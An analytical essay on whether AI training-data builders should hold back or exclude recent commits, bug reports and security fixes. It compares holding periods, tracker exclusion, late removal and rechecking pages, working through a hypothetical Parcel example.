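The lag between a model's cutoff and its release already provides part of the delay. If a builder wants every item to be at least 180 days old at release, a model released 129 days after its cutoff needs a holding period of only 51 days, while one released after 30 days needs 150. Companies that update their models often would therefore need longer holding periods, which would cancel much of the benefit of frequent updates.

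The data loss is small and temporary. GH Archive covers nearly 16 years, and 90 days is less than 2% of that, though probably more than 2% of the events because GitHub has grown. The larger drawback is that information about new software reaches the model three months later.

### Excluding trackers and mailing lists

A builder could also exclude everything from sources that often publish details of flaws, such as Chromium's tracker, Mozilla's tracker and the Linux kernel's mailing lists. This takes little work for web pages. According to *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, Common Crawl publishes an index with the site name and fetch time of every page, so a builder can drop a whole site without reading its pages.

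Unlike a holding period, this rule works however old the report is. It would have excluded the Chromium report that Google's tracker opened in May 2026, and it would exclude any report there that stays unfixed for ten years. But it wouldn't exclude news articles about the Chromium report or copies of it on archive sites.

It also works poorly on GitHub, where most projects keep their code and bug reports on the same site. The builder could exclude every address that leads to an issue or pull request, but would also lose all discussion of harmless bugs. This would have removed about 30 billion tokens from Lozhkov and colleagues' largest training set, including many explanations of why developers changed their code.

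A rule that is too broad also discards useful material. Lozhkov and colleagues included the Linux documentation from kernel.org in their training data, and blocking the whole domain to exclude the kernel's mailing lists would remove that documentation too. To avoid this, builders would have to maintain a list of narrower addresses, which would miss small projects whose trackers nobody thought to add.

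Some ordinary quality filters remove unfixed reports by accident. Lozhkov and colleagues dropped issues with messages shorter than 200 characters, which might have removed a brief entry such as Parcel's "Crash on long message". *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* dropped issues with no response, which may include flaws that maintainers overlooked. It also masked blocks of code, which would hide a proof of concept posted in a code block but not a description in plain words. These filters tend to keep detailed reports that people discussed, which may be the most useful to an attacker.

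### Late removal

With late removal, the builder collects everything and checks it against new advisories just before training. Suppose a crawler copied Parcel's commit on 30 March and training was due to begin in May. The builder would see the advisory of 14 April, identify the fix and remove it because many users had not yet updated.

This catches flaws disclosed between the crawl and the start of training, but it misses those still undisclosed when training starts, which the builder most wants to exclude. Once an advisory lets the builder identify a fix, attackers can read the advisory too. Removal can then help only while users are still installing the update, which took another 62 days in Parcel's case.

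Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, used a similar method with the aim of replacing faulty code in training data with corrected versions. They calculated a fingerprint for each file in The Stack v2 and looked it up in World of Code, a database with more than 26 billion versions of files from public projects. If a later commit had changed the file, they searched the commit message for words that indicated a bug fix or a security fix.

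Newer versions were found for 17% of the files, and 17% of those versions were bug fixes. Even the cleaned version of The Stack v2 contained files affected by 6,947 known flaws. The method therefore works on a very large corpus, but it relies on commit messages, which give little information when a fix is silent.

Removing a single commit may also leave many copies of the repaired code. Chopra studied 2,229 bug fixes from 12 Python projects and found that a typical fix appeared in 18 later versions of the files it changed, or 24 counting other branches. Searching every version for the added lines finds these copies, but it is less reliable for very short fixes. In 9.1% of fixes with at most two substantial lines, the same lines already existed before the fix, so a search for Parcel's one-line check could flag unrelated code.

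Dataset makers already remove material after publication for other reasons. According to BigCode's *The Stack*, version 1.2 of the original Stack dropped code that its owners had asked to have removed, along with some files flagged as malicious. But anyone who had downloaded version 1.1 could keep the old files, and removing a file from the dataset doesn't change models already trained on it.

### A second visit

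A crawler could revisit each page before training and drop any that are no longer public. This would exclude a tracker entry that maintainers had restricted after noticing that it described a security flaw, but not a report that nobody had recognised as dangerous, because that page would still be public.

A second visit should check whether a page is still public, not whether its text is the same, because excluding every changed page could discard much of the collection. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) rechecked the web addresses of 3.3 million images collected in 2018. Dropping only the images that were no longer online would have removed about 12% of the collection, while also dropping those that had changed would have removed two-thirds. Bug reports would differ from images, but an active report also changes whenever someone adds a comment.

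Later Common Crawl releases can replace some of these visits, because each includes a record of failed page requests. But a page missing from a later release may still be public, since Common Crawl doesn't visit every page each month.

Checking GitHub's discussions would be harder. GitHub limits how many requests a user can make through its API, which is partly why *SWE-rebench V2* copied whole repositories instead. A dataset builder with 108.1 million threads might have to check only those from the past year or those that mention a crash. The first option misses older reports, and the second again requires a way to recognise dangerous ones.

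### Three items in Parcel's repository

Suppose a builder freezes a corpus on 31 May 2026 with a 90-day holding period, so that only items first seen by 2 March can enter. Parcel has three relevant items: the length-check fix, which reached users in a release 12 days after the merge; a silent fix that developers merged on 20 April and never disclosed; and a public bug report from 10 June 2023 describing a flaw that remains unfixed.

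| Item | First public | In the May corpus? | Holding period ends | Risk when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-check fix | 24 March 2026 | No | 22 June 2026 | Over for most users, who had updated by 15 June |
| Silent fix | 20 April 2026 | No | 19 July 2026 | Continues for users who update only after an advisory |
| Unfixed report | 10 June 2023 | Yes | 8 September 2023 | Continues for everyone with the affected code |

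The holding period works as intended for the first fix. It also keeps the silent fix out of the May corpus, but a corpus frozen in August would include it even though users had received no advisory to update. The report entered the permitted period almost three years earlier, so the holding period does not exclude the report of the flaw that puts the most users at risk.

The other rules have limited effect. Late removal could catch the length-check fix, but the other two items have no advisory to match. A second visit would find all three still public. Only a ban on Parcel's tracker would exclude the old report, but it would also exclude every harmless report there.

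### Unreliable dates and extra copies

A builder who relies on the dates inside a repository may end the holding period too soon. Each commit has an author date, which normally records when someone wrote the change, and a commit date, which records when someone applied it to a repository. *The Sound of Silence* notes that developers can change the commit date by rewriting the history. *Constructing Temporal Networks of OSS Programming Language Ecosystems* (2023) points out that both dates can be wrong because they depend on the developer's computer clock. Developers can also set both dates deliberately.

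*Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) describes a common cause of misleading dates. When developers rebase commits (reapply them on top of newer work), git keeps the author dates but resets the commit dates. A crawler can therefore date a commit earlier or later than its publication, depending on which date it reads.

Suppose Parcel's developer wrote the fix on 4 March, while the flaw was under embargo. A 90-day holding period counted from the author date would end on 2 June, nearly two weeks before most users had updated. A period counted from the patch's publication on 24 March would end on 22 June.

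The date when someone else first saw the commit is safer. Malware researchers have the same problem, because whoever makes a malicious program can falsify the date stored in it. *Trouble With Time* (2026) considers the date when someone first submitted the program to a scanning service more reliable, though the program may be older. This error is harmless for a holding period, because a late first sighting only makes the period longer.

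Software Heritage records when and where it observed each item. GH Archive also has event dates recorded by GitHub, which developers can't set on their own computers. Since January 2025, GitHub itself has offered only the last 30 days of events, according to its *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API* (2024). A company starting its first crawl would therefore need an outside archive, or have to wait 90 days, to tell new commits from old ones.

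A crawler would also have to exclude copies of a repository. Developers often make forks, which are separate copies they can change, and other sites keep mirrors. *Forking Without Clicking* (2020) examined 41.4 million repositories and found that 48% shared at least one commit with another. GitHub's own labels alone would have missed possible forks making up between 3.8% and 16% of repositories. A crawler that blocked only Parcel's official repository could therefore still collect the fix from an unblocked copy.

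Git calculates a commit's identifier from its contents and history, so builders can find exact copies on other sites by searching for the same identifier. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) explains that researchers can use shared histories to connect forks across GitHub and GitLab. A builder could apply the holding period to an identifier wherever it appears. But rebasing changes the identifier, and a developer who pastes the repaired lines into another project creates a new commit with no visible connection to the old one.

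GH Archive retains deleted issues and comments, according to Killer Skills' *GitHub Archive*. The builder would therefore have to check the original page on GitHub to learn that the text had been deleted, because it would still be available on a second visit to GH Archive. The same problem applies to archived copies of the Chromium report, but the builder would first have to work out which page each copy came from.

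### A current file already contains the fix

Holding back Parcel's commit does not remove the repaired line from a current snapshot of the file. The builder could use a snapshot from 90 days earlier, but that would contain the vulnerable code. Jahanshahi and Mockus worry that models trained on such code will reproduce its mistakes, so they want builders to use the newest versions, which a strict holding period for snapshots would prevent.

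Accepting the current snapshot is probably better. A model can learn from it that parsers should check lengths, which is useful, but not that this particular check was added last week. Someone with an older snapshot could compare the two, but they could just as easily compare versions in the public repository. The builder can limit the holding period to edits, pull requests and discussions, where the text connects the old code to the repair.

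Full-file histories need more care because they contain versions from before and after the fix. Builders sometimes group similar versions and keep only one from each group. When Chopra ran a widely used program for this on whole histories, it kept the current version of only 52% of files in typical repositories and 40% in large, long-established ones. The program ignored dates when choosing which version to keep, so whether the surviving file contained a recent fix would have depended partly on chance. The result would be predictable if builders applied the holding period first and then kept the newest permitted version.

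### Has anyone documented such a rule?

No AI laboratory or dataset maker appears to have published a rule that delays or excludes recent material to protect undisclosed flaws. Lozhkov and colleagues list five kinds of cleaning for The Stack v2 and its added data: removing duplicates, malicious code (59,442 files, or 0.009% of the total), test answers, personal information and code whose owners opted out. None of these steps delays the inclusion of recent material.

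Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* also offers an opt-out and mentions no special treatment for recent or security-related changes. Maintainers worried about silent fixes could ask to have their repository removed, but this would exclude all its code to hide a few commits. Before training StarCoder2, BigCode removed 1,561 repositories at the request of only 91 users and organisations. Laboratories that don't describe their data in detail may apply private rules, but outsiders can't check.

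Makers of training data for coding agents use similar rules to keep tests fair. According to Chopra, they avoid leaking the answers to SWE-bench, a test based on real bug fixes, by excluding its repositories or using only data from before its cutoff date. Companies could adapt these methods for security fixes with little new development.

The closest published proposal for a holding period concerns Wikipedia. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* showed that someone could insert false text just before Wikipedia copied its pages for public download, and suggested holding the copy while trusted editors corrected it. Extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikipedia's editors can find and remove vandalism during the delay, but an undisclosed security fix may look no more suspicious after 90 days than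 it did on the first day.

Slow collection has accidentally provided some protection. A corpus that relied on Software Heritage in early 2025 would have missed most fixes from the previous year. This protection may not last, because Software Heritage plans to cut its delay to days or weeks. GitHub (2025) also announced that events that used to take up to eight hours to appear would become available almost immediately.

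### Is a short delay worth having?

A holding period, which leaves out everything new, is easy to apply and needs no list of suspicious commits. Because it doesn't single out particular commits, the gaps in a published corpus don't reveal which ones look like security fixes.

The main objection is that models become outdated. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* points out that a model trained on old code lacks information about new programming frameworks, language versions and interfaces. A builder can reduce this problem by including documentation and current files immediately and delaying only edits and discussions. The model would still learn how to use new software, but its training data would contain fewer explanations of why developers had recently changed it.

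Excluding recent fixes from training data might also hurt defenders, because a model trained on them could help a Linux distributor spot one that needed to reach users quickly. But the distributor can give the model new commits directly, which is more reliable than relying on its training.

Attackers can do the same, and a holding period doesn't stop them, so the case for a delay is modest even though its drawbacks are small. The case is strongest for companies that release models within a few weeks of their training cutoff, and weakest for those that already take longer to release a model than most users take to update.

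### Could search tools wait too?

Companies that provide search tools to AI models could delay the models' live access to new commits and bug reports, perhaps by 90 days, while still showing advisories and release notes. Users would learn about updates on time, but a model would have more trouble finding the underlying changes.

Hiding recent information from an agent takes more than changing its search results. *SWE-Time* (2026) tested how well coding agents understood a project at a chosen point in its past, which meant keeping later information from them. In some tasks it removed the repository's entire history. It also restricted network access, cleaned the problem descriptions and had people check all 1,661 cases for hints. A public search service couldn't have people check billions of pages, and an attacker could avoid its delay by copying the repository directly from GitHub.

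The delay would also interfere with legitimate work. A programmer who asks an agent to investigate a bug that appeared yesterday needs the agent to read yesterday's commits and reports. Exempting repositories that a user opens directly would solve this, but an attacker could use the same exemption for any repository they chose to open.

Revisiting pages after the first crawl would suit search tools better than model training. If a project has restricted a bug report since the first visit, the search service can confirm that the page is no longer public and stop showing its stored copy. Few legitimate users need the withdrawn page, and the service can remove it from the index the same day, which isn't possible with a model that has memorised the report.
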